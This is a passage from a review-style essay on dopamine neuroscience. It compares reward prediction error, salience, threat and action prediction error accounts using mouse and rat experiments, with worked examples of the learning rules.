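Dudhabhate and Costa judge that RPE-like patterns are clearest in the nucleus accumbens, so salience is a bigger problem for the textbook account if it also governs dopamine there. Kutlu, Zachry and colleagues (2021), in *Dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens core signals perceived saliency*, measured release there with a fluorescent sensor. Mice first learned that a tone meant they could earn sugar water by poking their noses into a port. The dopamine response to the tone grew and the response to the sugar shrank, as RPE predicts. The mice then learned that a different tone meant a poke would prevent a series of foot shocks. The shocks raised dopamine, and the increase grew as the mice got better at avoiding them.

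In another experiment, the researchers trained mice to poke for sugar and then replaced the sugar with a shock. The first shock was much worse than the mice expected, yet dopamine rose. On the next trial, the tone also produced a larger dopamine response than before, although it now predicted a shock.

Dopamine rose more for stronger shocks and for larger amounts of sugar water or bitter quinine, so intensity affected the response in the same direction for good and bad stimuli. But the response to a mild shock of 0.3 milliamperes disappeared over 50 repetitions. A shock of 1 milliampere then restored it, though only to about the level that the first mild shock had produced. Kutlu and colleagues concluded that dopamine tracks perceived salience. They define this as the intensity of a stimulus multiplied by the attention it receives, which is greater when the stimulus is novel.

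They also considered an unsigned error, the size of a mistaken prediction regardless of its direction. When a tone led to a shock on 80 percent of trials, a mouse that had learned the odds would have an unsigned error of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 if the shock came and 0.8 if it did not. Dopamine rose in both cases, but more when the shock came. This is weaker evidence against an unsigned error than it seems, because a shock is also a forceful stimulus, and a response to its force could add to the response to a small error. Kutlu, Tat and colleagues also reported a rise after a missing shock in *Dopamine release at the time of a predicted aversive outcome*. That rise fits ordinary RPE, since no shock is better than an expected one.

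Kutlu, Zachry, Melugin and colleagues (2022) found that a burst of white noise with no consequences raised dopamine in the accumbens the first time mice heard it, and less with each repetition. They also presented a tone or a light without consequences 33 times in each of four sessions, then paired both this cue and a new one with shocks. At first the mice froze less at the familiar cue, which also triggered a smaller dopamine response, but both differences had disappeared by the second session of shocks. Psychologists call this slower learning latent inhibition. Stimulating dopamine axons during the earlier presentations prevented it, and silencing them made it last longer. The Rescorla-Wagner rule cannot explain latent inhibition, because it requires a prediction error for learning, and a new cue with no consequences produces none.

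RPE can explain part of this. A new sound might signal a reward, so hearing it produces a small positive prediction error until the animal learns that no reward follows. That would account for the fading response to white noise, but not for the rise when a shock replaced sugar. Kutlu and colleagues also found that after long training the response to a cue for shock dipped below baseline, as RPE predicts. They argue that the dip doesn't support RPE, because the mice were already freezing at the cue before it appeared. That argument assumes the circuits that control freezing learn no faster than those that control dopamine, which may not be true.

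Other recordings from the accumbens conflict with theirs. In 2008 Mitchell Roitman and colleagues infused quinine into rats' mouths and saw dopamine fall. They recorded from the shell of the accumbens rather than its core, which may explain the difference.

### Many signals in a virtual maze

Simple tasks can reveal few differences between neurons. Engelhard, Finkelstein and colleagues (2019), in *Specialized coding of sensory, motor and cognitive variables in VTA dopamine neurons*, used a more demanding task, in which 20 mice ran through a virtual T-shaped maze. White towers appeared briefly on either side of the stem. The mice received water if they turned towards the side with more towers, and a tone and a three-second delay if they turned the other way. They chose correctly 78 percent of the time. A microscope recorded the calcium activity of 303 individual dopamine neurons through a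 small lens implanted above the ventral tegmental area.

While the mice ran down the stem, activity varied with movement (speed, acceleration or direction of view) in 45 percent of the neurons, with whether the previous trial had earned water in 31 percent, with position in 30 percent and with the towers in 25 percent. In 23 percent, it varied with whether the mouse was about to choose correctly. All of these neurons were more active before mistakes, which is odd for a signal that should rise with expected reward. Some neurons belonged to more than one of these groups. The activity of most position-sensitive neurons ramped up along the stem, but in some it ramped down. After the mouse chose, however, 77 percent of the neurons responded to the outcome, most of them more strongly to water than to its absence.

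The neurons fell into five clusters, each dominated by one variable during the run, and neighbours tended to belong to the same cluster. Every cluster responded to reward. The mouse's behaviour and surroundings explained 26 percent of the variation in a typical neuron's activity. Adding the activity of other neurons recorded at the same time raised this to 51 percent, so the neurons had more in common than their tuning suggests. *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* (Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) likewise reports individual neurons that mixed reward with behavioural variables, in patterns that depended on where in the striatum they projected. Steven Byrnes draws on Engelhard's findings in his model of the brain.

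### How partial errors can add up to a full one

The Princeton theorist Nathaniel Daw told The Transmitter that he had expected ordinary RPE to explain Engelhard's data, but it did not. In 2024 Rachel Lee, Daw, Engelhard and colleagues proposed that each dopamine neuron computes a prediction error from only part of the information about the animal's situation.

Their model starts from a common way of estimating value, which Gershman (2017), in *Dopamine, Inference, and Uncertainty*, sets out. The brain describes the current situation with a list of features, x₁, x₂ and so on, such as the animal's position or the towers it has seen. Each feature has a weight, and value is the weighted sum:

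V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Learning changes each weight in proportion to its feature and to the TD error δ. Because value is a sum, δ is also a sum, with one term for each feature plus the reward. Lee and colleagues assign each term to a different neuron and divide the reward r equally among the N neurons:

δᵢ = r/N + wᵢ[γxᵢ(next) − xᵢ(now)]

Suppose three neurons each handle one feature: being in the near half of the maze (weight 0.6), being in the far half (weight 0.6), and having seen clearly more towers on one side (weight 0.3). Each feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent. The water is worth 0.9, γ is 1, and all features return to 0 when the trial ends.

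| Event | Near-half neuron | Far-half neuron | Tower neuron | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse crosses into the far half | −0.6 | +0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Towers clearly favour one side | 0 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Water arrives, as expected | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Water fails to arrive | 0 | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.9 |

The sum equals the ordinary TD error in every row. Crossing the maze changes the activity of two neurons although the expected reward stays the same, so the model can produce strong responses to position without any overall error. When the trial ends, every neuron is 0.3 more active with water than without it. The model thus reproduces Engelhard's main finding of varied responses during the run and a shared response to reward.

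The model learns correctly only if dopamine from differently tuned neurons mixes before it acts on synapses in the striatum, so that each synapse receives the sum of the neurons' errors. In Kamin's blocking experiment, the noise already had a weight of 1 when the light was added with a weight of 0. With two neurons and an outcome of 1, the noise neuron's error is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and the light neuron's is 0.5 − 0 = +0.5. These errors sum to zero, so the light gains no weight. If the synapses for the light received dopamine only from the light neuron, the light would gain weight and there would be no blocking.

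Joshua Dudman, whose experiments with Coddington linked dopamine responses to the timing of movement, objects in The Transmitter that the model fits the data only qualitatively. Lee and colleagues took their features from an artificial neural network trained on the same maze. The simulated neurons vary in broadly the same way as real ones, but nobody measured those features in a mouse's brain. The model shows that the mixture of responses is compatible with RPE, but it doesn't show that the neurons compute it. A theorist free to choose the features could also describe almost any response during the run as an error about one of them. A stricter test would record many of the neurons that supply one patch of striatum and check whether their signals add up to a TD error.

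### Optimistic and pessimistic neurons

Dopamine neurons can also differ from one another even if they all signal reward prediction errors. In 2020 Will Dabney of the AI company DeepMind and colleagues, including Uchida, proposed that different neurons use different predictions of the same reward. In ordinary TD, positive and negative errors change a prediction at the same rate. In their model, called distributional coding, some neurons give more weight to positive errors and others to negative errors, which makes their predictions optimistic or pessimistic respectively.

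Suppose a cue leads to either no juice or eight drops, with equal probability.

| Neuron | Learning rate for positive errors | Learning rate for negative errors | Prediction after learning | Error if three drops arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2 drops | +1 |
| Balanced | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4 drops | −1 |
| Optimistic | 0.3 | 0.1 | 6 drops | −3 |

The pessimistic prediction settles at 2 because the upward and downward corrections balance there. Eight drops raise it by 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, and no juice lowers it by 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. If the cue always led to four drops, all three predictions would settle at 4. The population can therefore distinguish a certain reward from a gamble with the same average, which a single value cannot do.

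Dabney and colleagues tested this on recordings from mice that received one of seven amounts of water. Neurons differed in the amount at which they switched from firing less to firing more, as in the last column of the table. Random variation could produce such differences, and in 2016 Neir Eshel and colleagues had concluded that dopamine neurons recorded in the same laboratory shared one response function and differed mainly in scale. The better evidence is that neurons with higher switching points also responded more steeply to positive errors than to negative ones, as the learning rule predicts. Dabney and colleagues also approximately reconstructed the distribution of rewards from the neurons' responses.

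Neurons may also discount future reward at different rates. A neuron with a discount factor of 0.5 per second assigns the same value, 0.5, to one drop after one second and two drops after two seconds. A neuron with a factor of 0.9 assigns them 0.9 and 1.62. Together, the two neurons carry information about amount and delay that neither carries alone.

Paul Masset and colleagues reported in 2025 that dopamine neurons in mice have different discount factors. A neuron's discount factor in a task with delayed rewards correlated with its factor in a virtual corridor, so the factor seems to be a property of the cell. These differences may explain why some neurons' activity ramps down as the animal approaches a reward. If value rises from 0.81 to 0.90 in one step, a neuron with a factor of 1 has an error of +0.09, while one with a factor of 0.8 has an error of 0.8 × 0.90 − 0.81 = −0.09. This explanation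 assumes that the neurons share one estimate of value but discount it differently.

Margarida Sousa, Joe Paton and colleagues combined both kinds of variation in another 2025 study. They used 450 milliseconds of activity after a cue to decode a map of how much reward was likely and when. The predicted times correlated with when the mice began to anticipate the reward.

### Which differences threaten the account

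Optimistic and pessimistic neurons, different discount factors and feature-specific errors all extend the textbook account by replacing its single number with many. They keep the ideas that dopamine signals errors about reward and that the brain uses these errors to learn value by a form of TD. But they require different anatomy. Distributional coding needs separate channels, because an optimistic prediction stays optimistic only if the synapses that store it receive errors from the matching neurons. The feature-specific model needs the channels to mix. Both models could be right, though probably about different synapses.

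Salience is a more serious challenge, because if a striatal neuron receives the same dopamine burst after juice and after an air puff, the burst doesn't indicate which event was good. The textbook account could still hold in part if salience signals went mainly to other regions, such as the dorsal striatum or the tail of the striatum, which receives signals about threats. Kutlu's recordings weaken that defence because they come from the accumbens core. Salience and RPE predict similar responses to sugar, so decades of successful reward experiments provide little evidence for one over the other. Their predictions differ when a shock replaces the sugar, and in that experiment dopamine changed in the direction that salience predicts.

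## Threat and action prediction errors in the tail of the striatum

Dopamine in the tail of the striatum barely responds to reward, which makes it the clearest exception to the claim that dopamine neurons broadcast a single RPE. Two research groups have studied this signal closely. A Harvard group led by Mitsuko Watabe-Uchida and Naoshige Uchida describes it as an error in predicting threats, while Marcus Stephenson-Jones's laboratory at University College London describes it as an error in predicting the animal's own actions. Both groups keep the idea that dopamine teaches by signalling errors.

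### A sensory region with its own dopamine supply

In *Multiple Dopamine Systems*, Watabe-Uchida and Uchida (2019) explain that the tail, at the back of the striatum, receives input from the visual and auditory cortex but not from the cortical areas for movement and touch. Its dopamine comes from neurons at the outer edge of the substantia nigra, whose axons do not spread into neighbouring parts of the striatum.

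In 2015 the Harvard group used a modified rabies virus to trace the inputs to dopamine neurons that project to eight brain regions. The ventral striatum was a major source of input to seven of these populations but sent little to the neurons that project to the tail. If the ventral striatum is the critic, the tail-projecting neurons lack a main source of the value estimates needed to compute an RPE. The central amygdala strongly influences them instead, according to *Corticonigral projections recruit substantia nigra pars lateralis dopaminergic neurons* (2025).

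Tsutsui-Kimura, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine in the tail of the striatum facilitates avoidance in threat–reward conflicts*, measured dopamine release at 66 sites in the striatum, one per mouse, while the mice heard tones of 50, 75 or 100 decibels and received 1, 3 or 10 microlitres of water. Louder tones lowered the dopamine response towards the front of the striatum and consistently raised it only in the tail.

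### Learning to avoid a threat

Air puffs and loud sounds strongly activated the dopamine axons in the tail, and more intense ones activated them more. Bitter tastes and missing rewards did not, although both reduced dopamine activity in the ventral striatum, so the axons in the tail do not respond to everything unpleasant. Water seemed to activate them in an early experiment, but the response shrank when the researchers masked the noise of its delivery. New cues activated the axons from the first presentation, and the response faded over tens of trials.

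Menegas, Akiti and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine neurons projecting to the posterior striatum reinforce avoidance of threatening stimuli*, tested what this signal does. Mice chose between two ports that delivered water. When the researchers used light to release dopamine in the ventral striatum as a mouse received water at one port, the mouse came to prefer that port. When they released dopamine in the tail instead, the mouse came to avoid the port. In another group of mice, they destroyed the dopamine neurons that supply the tail. Unlike normal mice, these mice did not avoid a port that delivered an air puff, but they still avoided a port that delivered a bitter taste or less water than the other.

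The same treatment changed how mice behaved around a new object. Normal mice made short, cautious visits for ten minutes or more. Mice without tail dopamine were just as cautious at first but began lingering beside the object within minutes. Because their first reactions were normal, Menegas and colleagues concluded that tail dopamine reinforces avoidance rather than producing it directly. Stimulating the neurons made mice cautious again around a familiar object, and they stayed cautious after the stimulation ended.

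The Harvard group calls the signal a threat prediction error, the difference between the threat an animal meets and the threat it predicted. The calculation is the same as in TD learning, with threat in place of reward. But dopamine in the tail does not dip when a predicted air puff fails to arrive, and it responds to new cues before the animal could know what they predict. Watabe-Uchida and Uchida argue that both departures from TD make sense, because an animal should start out wary and should not forget a danger too quickly. Their explanation is reasonable, but they offered it after seeing the data, and an error that only rises cannot correct a prediction that is too high. In a fear-learning study presented at a conference, Zafiri, Salinas-Hernández and colleagues (2024) also found that these neurons signal an aversive prediction error and that animals need them while acquiring the fear.

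### Why some mice stay afraid of a harmless object

Mice differ greatly in how they respond to a new object. Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues linked these differences to dopamine in the tail of the striatum in *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction* (2022). They filmed 26 mice in a large arena. At first every mouse approached the object nose first, with its rear end pointing away. Some mice later relaxed and exposed their rear ends to the object, while others never did. Mice that met a familiar object in an unexpected place also began cautiously but relaxed sooner.

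Destroying the dopamine supply to the tail of the striatum made mice relax more often, in a comparison of 17 treated and 17 untreated animals. In another 15 mice, dopamine rose as the mouse reached an object and turned to retreat. Mice with larger dopamine responses spent less time near the object.

Akiti and colleagues modelled this by giving a new object a threat prediction before anything bad has happened. Suppose the learning rate is 0.2, γ is 1, and a mouse starts with a threat prediction of 0.8 at the object and 0 just before it. On each visit, the prediction just before the object moves a fifth of the way towards the prediction at the object. Nothing bad then happens, so the prediction at the object falls by a fifth. Over the first five visits, the prediction just before the object becomes 0.16, 0.26, 0.31, 0.33 and 0.33, and then it declines.

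If the mouse stays away whenever this prediction exceeds 0.3, it stops visiting after the third time and never learns that the object is harmless. If its initial prediction is 0.4 instead of 0.8, the prediction just before the object never rises above 0.16, so the mouse keeps visiting until its fear is gone. A difference in the first response can therefore make one mouse bold and another permanently timid.

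The model relies on negative errors to reduce fear, but tail dopamine did not dip when a predicted air puff failed to arrive. Some other signal might do this part of the learning. Akiti and colleagues also built a model in which the tail signals salience and too much salience causes avoidance, and it produced similar behaviour. Their experiments are good evidence that tail dopamine promotes avoidance, but weaker evidence that it signals an error in predicting threat.

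### Choosing between water and safety

Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues created a conflict between threat and reward. Thirsty mice could leave a shelter to drink from a spout 40 centimetres away, but a large toy dinosaur head stood at the far end of the arena. When a mouse crossed an invisible line 30 centimetres from the shelter, the head lunged back and forth with a loud roar until the mouse returned. The head never hurt the mice. All 24 mice crossed the line the first time, and most then fled without drinking. Later that day they increasingly turned back before the line, but over the following days they reached the water more often.

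Tail dopamine rose when the toy charged but not when mice drank in sessions without it. In 19 mice, those with larger dopamine responses to the charge failed to get the water on more trials (a correlation of 0.69). Six mice treated to remove their tail dopamine reached the water on the first trial with the toy, but they ran back to the shelter as quickly as six controls, so they had evidently noticed the toy. The two groups collected water equally well without the toy. Raising tail dopamine with a drug made six other mice avoid a small toy that most untreated mice ignored.

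These results fit the separate axes for value and threat that Siciliano, Mills and Tye (2018) describe in *Double threat in striatal dopamine signaling*. If the brain represented threat only as negative value, a system devoted to threat would be unnecessary. The effect on the first trial also shows that tail dopamine influences behaviour before the mouse has had a chance to learn about the toy. Menegas and colleagues had found no effect on first reactions to air puffs. Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues suggest that the results differ because a mouse has to estimate the danger from a charging toy, whereas an air puff hits its eye directly.

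The researchers also found evidence that dopamine both affects neurons in the tail immediately and produces learning in them. D1 neurons, the class of striatal neurons that dopamine excites, responded more strongly to a sight and sound when the researchers activated dopamine axons at the same time. In the next session, the response was still strong without the activation, while in untreated mice it had faded. Destroying D1 neurons in the tail made mice less likely to avoid the toy.

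Destroying the other main class, D2 neurons, hardly changed behaviour on the first day but prevented mice from overcoming their fear later. A drug that kept the dopamine receptors on D2 neurons active also slowed the mice's recovery. Mice may therefore lose their fear when dopamine stays low for long enough, even if it never dips below baseline.

### An error about actions

An action prediction error (APE) is the difference between the action taken and how strongly it was predicted in that situation, regardless of reward. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019) proposed in *Habits Without Values* that animals could form habits by learning from such errors. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) reported in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* that dopamine in the tail of the striatum behaves like an APE.

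The mice poked their noses into a central port and heard a half-second burst of overlapping tones. Mostly high tones meant water was available at a port on one side, and mostly low tones meant it was available on the other. The table gives the number of mice in each main test and the effect size, Cohen's d. This is the difference between two averages divided by a measure of the variation between animals. By convention, 0.8 is a large effect, though estimates from groups this small are imprecise.

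| Test | Mice | Result | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail destroyed before training | 11, and 10 controls | Lower best performance | 1.70 |
| | | Slower learning | 2.04 |
| Tail dopamine removed before training | 9, and 5 controls | Lower best performance | 2.39 |
| | | Slower learning | 1.71 |
| Last training session compared with first | 9 | Smaller dopamine response | 1.19 |
| Same action for the same sound as last time | 6 | Smaller dopamine response | 1.72 |
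| New sound before a familiar action | 6 | Larger dopamine response | 1.81 |
| Dopamine stimulated at the choice, weaker light | 10 | Bias towards the reinforced side | 1.46 |
| Dopamine stimulated at the choice, stronger light | 7 | Bias towards the reinforced side | 2.07 |

The damaged mice learned normally at first. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Scientists discover new way the brain learns* (2025), an account from the laboratory's own institute, reports that once the mice were choosing correctly 60 to 70 percent of the time, the control mice began to improve rapidly, while the damaged mice continued at their earlier pace. Removing tail dopamine did not slow the mice's movements. Greenstreet and colleagues also infused the tail with a drug that blocks a receptor involved in changing synapses. The drug impaired learning but had no effect on mice that already knew the task. The tail therefore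 seems to store what the mice learn, rather than only helping them hear the sound or make the turn.

Dopamine in the tail rose when a mouse turned away from the recorded side of the brain. It rose just as much when the researchers left out the sound, and it also rose during turns in an open arena. However, task events explained only about 5.5 percent of the variation in tail dopamine over a whole session, compared with 31 percent in the ventral striatum. These figures understate the effect of task events because they include long periods when the mouse was not doing the task, but most of the variation in the tail remains unexplained.

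The signal shrank as the mice learned which way they would turn after each sound, even after the researchers accounted for changes in speed and turning angle. A signal that simply reflected movement should stay the same as long as the movement does. The researchers also made a familiar turn unpredictable again by replacing one of the sounds with white noise. The response to the turn grew, as an action prediction error should. The new sound alone is unlikely to explain this increase, because white noise produced no significant response when the mice heard it while exploring an arena.

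The signal also did not change significantly when a port delivered 6 microlitres of water instead of the usual 2, or none at all. Nor did it change when one port began to deliver the larger amount regularly, so it reflected neither the reward received nor the reward expected. Dopamine in the ventral striatum changed in both cases, as RPE predicts. However, the researchers excluded eight mice because their recordings responded to reward. They checked the fibre's location in six of these mice and found it outside the tail each time, which largely justifies the exclusion. Even so, they selected the recordings partly for the lack of response to reward that they then reported.

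That insensitivity to reward is a problem for the feature-specific RPE model of Lee, Daw and colleagues, which gives every neuron an equal share of the response to reward. The Transmitter nevertheless describes the model as a way to explain neurons biased towards threats or actions.

To test whether the dopamine signal drives learning, Greenstreet and colleagues stimulated dopamine release in the tail on one side of the brain as mice made their choice, on trials when the sound called for a turn to the opposite side. The mice gradually came to favour that turn. They were no more likely to make it on the stimulated trials themselves, so the dopamine was not simply making them turn that way. Stimulating the tail when the mice reached a side port produced no significant bias, and neither did stimulating the ventral striatum at the moment of choice. Mice were also more likely to repeat a choice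 after a larger natural dopamine response in the tail, although this result comes from only four animals.

### How a habit can form without value

The APE rule resembles the TD rule, but it contains neither reward nor value:

| | Error | Update |
|---|---|---|
| TD | δ = r + γV(next state) − V(state) | V(state) ← V(state) + αδ |
| APE | δₐ = 1 − A(sound, action) | A(sound, action) ← A(sound, action) + εδₐ |

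Here A is how strongly the sound predicts the action, and ε is a learning rate. The 1 stands for the action the animal has just taken. Greenstreet and colleagues never saw dopamine dip when a mouse acted, so in the version they compared with their recordings, the strengths of the other actions stay the same.

Suppose a mouse turns left after a high tone on five trials, earning water worth 1 on the first three and nothing on the last two. Both learning rates are 0.5 to make the comparison easy, although a real habit probably forms more slowly. Each trial ends with the outcome, so the TD error is the water received minus the value predicted.

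| Trial | Water | RPE | Value afterwards | APE | Habit strength afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.88 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.44 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.97 |

As long as the mouse gets water for turning left, the action's value and habit strength are identical. When the water stops, the value drops sharply, but the habit continues to strengthen because the mouse is still turning left. An animal could therefore keep repeating an action that is no longer rewarded.

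An animal that learned only from APE could not discover which actions are rewarded. A naive mouse turns left and right about equally often after a high tone, so APE strengthens both turns equally, even though only the left turn is rewarded with water. In Greenstreet and colleagues' simulations, a learner with APE alone never performed better than chance. It needs an RPE system to make the rewarded turn more common. APE then strengthens that turn more often than the other, making it even more common. A simulated learner with both systems outperformed one with RPE alone only after it had developed a preference, much as the control mice came to outperform the mice with damage to the tail of the striatum.

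This two-teacher model must also explain why silencing the tail disrupts the performance of expert mice. If the RPE system had taught them the task, it should still be able to perform it. Greenstreet and colleagues therefore assumed that the RPE system's preferences for actions fade once rewards stop being surprising, leaving the tail in control. The model does not work without this assumption, though other findings about the striatum support it. As predicted, silencing tail neurons made little difference early in training and a growing difference once the mice were choosing correctly more than 65 percent of the time.

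The model offers a simple explanation for why habits persist when their rewards lose value. In monkeys, associations that depend on the same region have lasted more than 100 days without reward. But the mouse experiments mainly show that the tail helps mice learn a consistent response to a sound, which doesn't establish that the response is a habit. In 2025 the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre said the laboratory was still testing whether habits require APE.

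### Whether the threat and action accounts can both be right

Differences in recording site probably do not explain the two groups' disagreement. Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues aimed 1.7 millimetres behind a landmark on the skull and 3.2 millimetres to the side, while Greenstreet and colleagues aimed 1.8 millimetres behind a nearby landmark and about 3.5 millimetres to the side. Greenstreet and colleagues also showed some of their mice a rapidly expanding dark spot overhead, which mimics an approaching predator, and saw threat responses in the same region where they had recorded action prediction errors.

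The tasks differed more, since the Harvard experiments used frightening or intense stimuli, which also make mice move, while the London task involved well-practised turns and no threat. Some of the supposed threat signal could therefore be APE. For example, dopamine in Akiti's experiment rose just as the mice turned to retreat, an action they might not have predicted. But APE cannot easily explain why mice without tail dopamine failed to avoid air puffs yet still avoided bitter tastes, since avoiding either requires the same action, choosing the other port. A threat prediction error also does not explain why dopamine depends on which way a mouse turns for water.

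Greenstreet and colleagues compared their recordings with models in which dopamine signals movement, novelty or salience, and none matched all the results. But they defined salience as a combination of value and novelty, whereas the Harvard group emphasises physical intensity. They also compared the general pattern of each model with the data instead of fitting its parameters. Their comparison is good evidence against a pure movement signal, but it did not test the threat account.

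The sharpest conflict is over the effects of stimulating dopamine axons in the tail. Menegas and colleagues found that mice avoided a port where they received this stimulation, whereas Greenstreet and colleagues saw no avoidance in a similar test, even with stronger light than they needed to bias choices. They suggest that two genetically distinct types of dopamine neuron supply the tail, one for threat and one for action. This could explain why both signals appear there, and other researchers have found such types that respond differently to threat and acceleration. But it does not obviously explain the conflicting stimulation results, because light that activates dopamine axons in general should activate both types.

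A better experiment would record the two types separately in mice that already perform the sound task well. Researchers could first add an air puff after some turns. A threat error should rise with the strength of the puff, whichever way the mouse turned, while the APE should stay small because the turn is as predictable as before. Removing the puffs and reversing which turn is correct for each sound should then raise the APE but not the threat error. Finally, stimulating each type alone could show whether one makes mice repeat a turn and the other makes them avoid a port.

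## Experiments that switch dopamine neurons on or off during learning

Researchers have to change dopamine directly to test the textbook account's third claim, that dopamine causes learning. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* (2025) traces this work to a 1954 paper, which found that electrical stimulation of certain brain regions reinforces behaviour. Later experiments with drugs and surgery showed that the effect depends on dopamine. But those methods often affected other cells too, and drugs act for much longer than a burst of dopamine lasts, two problems that optogenetics largely avoids.

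### Creating an error with light

In Kamin's blocking procedure, an animal first learns that one cue predicts a reward, then sees that cue together with a new one before the same reward. The animal normally learns nothing about the new cue. On the reward prediction error account, this is because the expected reward produces no error. If dopamine bursts signal that error, an artificial burst at the moment of reward should make the animal learn about the new cue. Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested this in rats in 2013. They activated dopamine neurons just as the expected reward arrived, and the rats later responded to the new cue. Rats that received the same stimulation between trials showed the usual blocking.

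TD learning also requires the dopamine burst at a reward-predicting cue to be an error, which can teach the animal about whatever came before the cue. The burst might instead be the prediction itself, which would be just as large. In 2020 Etienne Maes, Mihaela Iordanova and colleagues tested which it was by silencing dopamine neurons at the start of a cue that already predicted food. In one experiment, they presented a new cue followed by the familiar one, and gave no food. If the familiar cue is worth 1 and the new cue is worth 0, the familiar cue's arrival produces an error of 1 − 0 = 1, and the new cue should gain value. Silencing the neurons prevented this learning.

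In the other experiment, the familiar cue and a new one came on together before food. The familiar cue's prediction of 1 cancels the error when the food arrives. If the burst at the cue carried that prediction, silencing it would make the food surprising again, and the rats would learn about the new cue. They did not learn about it, so the burst acts as an error rather than as the prediction.

Another possible explanation for Steinberg's result is that the burst made the food more rewarding, which could undo a block just as Kamin's stronger shock did. Usypchuk, Maes and colleagues tested this in *Rewarding Value or Prediction Error* (2022) by giving rats a chance to get used to the burst. In the first phase, a lamp predicted sugar pellets. In the second, a sound joined the lamp before the same pellets. One group received two seconds of dopamine stimulation with the pellets in both phases.

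Suppose the pellets are worth 1 and the burst adds 0.5 to their value. The lamp comes to predict 1.5. The outcome is still worth 1.5 when the sound is added, so the rats should learn nothing about the sound. If the burst is instead the error itself, the rats cannot learn to expect it, so they should learn about the sound.

These rats did learn, spending as much time at the food port during the added sound as during an unblocked control sound. Rats in three comparison groups, which lacked the light-sensitive protein or received the stimulation at other points in training, spent at least 10 percentage points less time there during the added sound. The experiment used 36 rats in all, so each group was small. *Dopamine and learning*, a Current Biology commentary by Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes (2025), reports the same conclusion from a new study, which is probably a later version of this one.

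The two accounts make different predictions only if the stimulation forces the error to be positive whatever the rat expects. If it only added 0.5 to the natural error, the lamp would still come to predict 1.5. The pellets would then produce a natural error of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which would cancel the added 0.5, and both accounts would predict blocking. The result suggests that the stimulation did force the error to be positive, at least at the strength Usypchuk and colleagues used.

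### Learning that one sound follows another

The fourth claim of the textbook account is that dopamine teaches value. Sensory preconditioning tests this claim because the animal first learns about events that have no value. The usual version uses four sounds, labeled A, B, C and D.

| Phase | What the rat experiences | What a value-only learner stores | What a learner with a map stores |
|---|---|---|---|
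| 1 | A then B; C then D; no food | Nothing, because every value and error is 0 | B follows A; D follows C |
| 2 | B then food; D then nothing | B is worth 1 | Food follows B |
| 3 | A alone; C alone | A and C are both worth 0 | A leads to B, which leads to food; C leads to D |

Rats in the third phase go to the food port more often during A than during C. An ordinary TD learner cannot do this, because A would gain value from B only if B followed A after B had become valuable, and the two sounds are never paired again. The rats must have learned in the first phase, when neither sound had any value, that B follows A.

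In 2017 Melissa Sharpe, Geoffrey Schoenbaum and colleagues tested whether dopamine helps rats learn links between sounds. They first taught rats that one sound followed another. They then played a new sound together with the first, again followed by the second. Rats normally learn nothing about the new sound in this situation, because they already expect the second one. But when the researchers activated dopamine neurons as the second sound began, the rats learned to link the new sound to it. After the second sound was paired with food, these rats went to the food port when they heard the new sound. In a separate experiment, silencing dopamine neurons at the transition between two sounds prevented rats from linking them.

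In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020) ran three experiments, with and without reward, to test whether the artificial burst simply gives value to the new sound. Cues that came before the stimulation did not gain value of their own, but the rats associated them with the particular sound or reward that followed. One test of value is whether an animal will work to hear a sound, and rats do not work to hear preconditioned sounds.

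These results show that dopamine can drive learning about neutral events, but not that it naturally signals errors about them. An artificial burst could instead help learning by drawing attention to the sounds, and learning might need some dopamine without using it as an error signal. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues therefore recorded natural dopamine release in 14 rats during sensory preconditioning (*Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, 2025). At first, all four sounds raised dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and the dorsomedial striatum. The responses shrank with repetition, but those to B and D, which the rats could predict, shrank faster and further than those to A and C.

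The researchers ran two more tests in the accumbens to find out what the rats had learned. In five rats, they reversed the pairs, so that B came before A and D before C, and the dopamine responses to B and D returned at once. In six other rats, they kept the order but swapped the second sounds, so that D followed A and B followed C. Dopamine rose again, although the response took up to a few seconds to develop. The rats had therefore learned which particular sound to expect.

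A value account can explain the faster decline for B and D. If a new sound is worth something because it might signal reward, A comes to predict B's small value, which makes B less surprising. Costa and colleagues reply that the response to A should then have grown, but it could have fallen anyway as the sounds became familiar. The swap is harder to explain this way, because B and D were equally familiar and neither had led to food, so exchanging them changed what the rats heard but not its value.

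Dopamine at the same sites also behaved like an RPE once B predicted food, more clearly in the accumbens than in the dorsomedial striatum. The errors about neutral sounds therefore did not come from a separate region such as the tail of the striatum. In the final test, six control rats responded more to A than to C, yet the two sounds raised dopamine about equally. A signal of inferred value should have been larger for A. Inactivating the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal region that supports inference, reduced both the dopamine response to A and the rats' preference for A over C.

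Dopamine may also help animals learn which reward is coming. Keiflin, Pribut and colleagues (2019), in *Ventral tegmental dopamine neurons participate in reward identity predictions*, found that stimulating dopamine neurons taught rats about the sensory features of a coming reward as well as its value. Kahnt and Schoenbaum (2025), in *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors*, review related work in rats and humans and conclude that dopamine carries much more information than value alone. For example, Yuji Takahashi and colleagues found in 2017 that dopamine neurons in rats responded when an expected reward changed flavour without becoming better or worse. Dopamine did not respond to a change of taste in the action-sequence experiment described earlier, so the effect is not universal.

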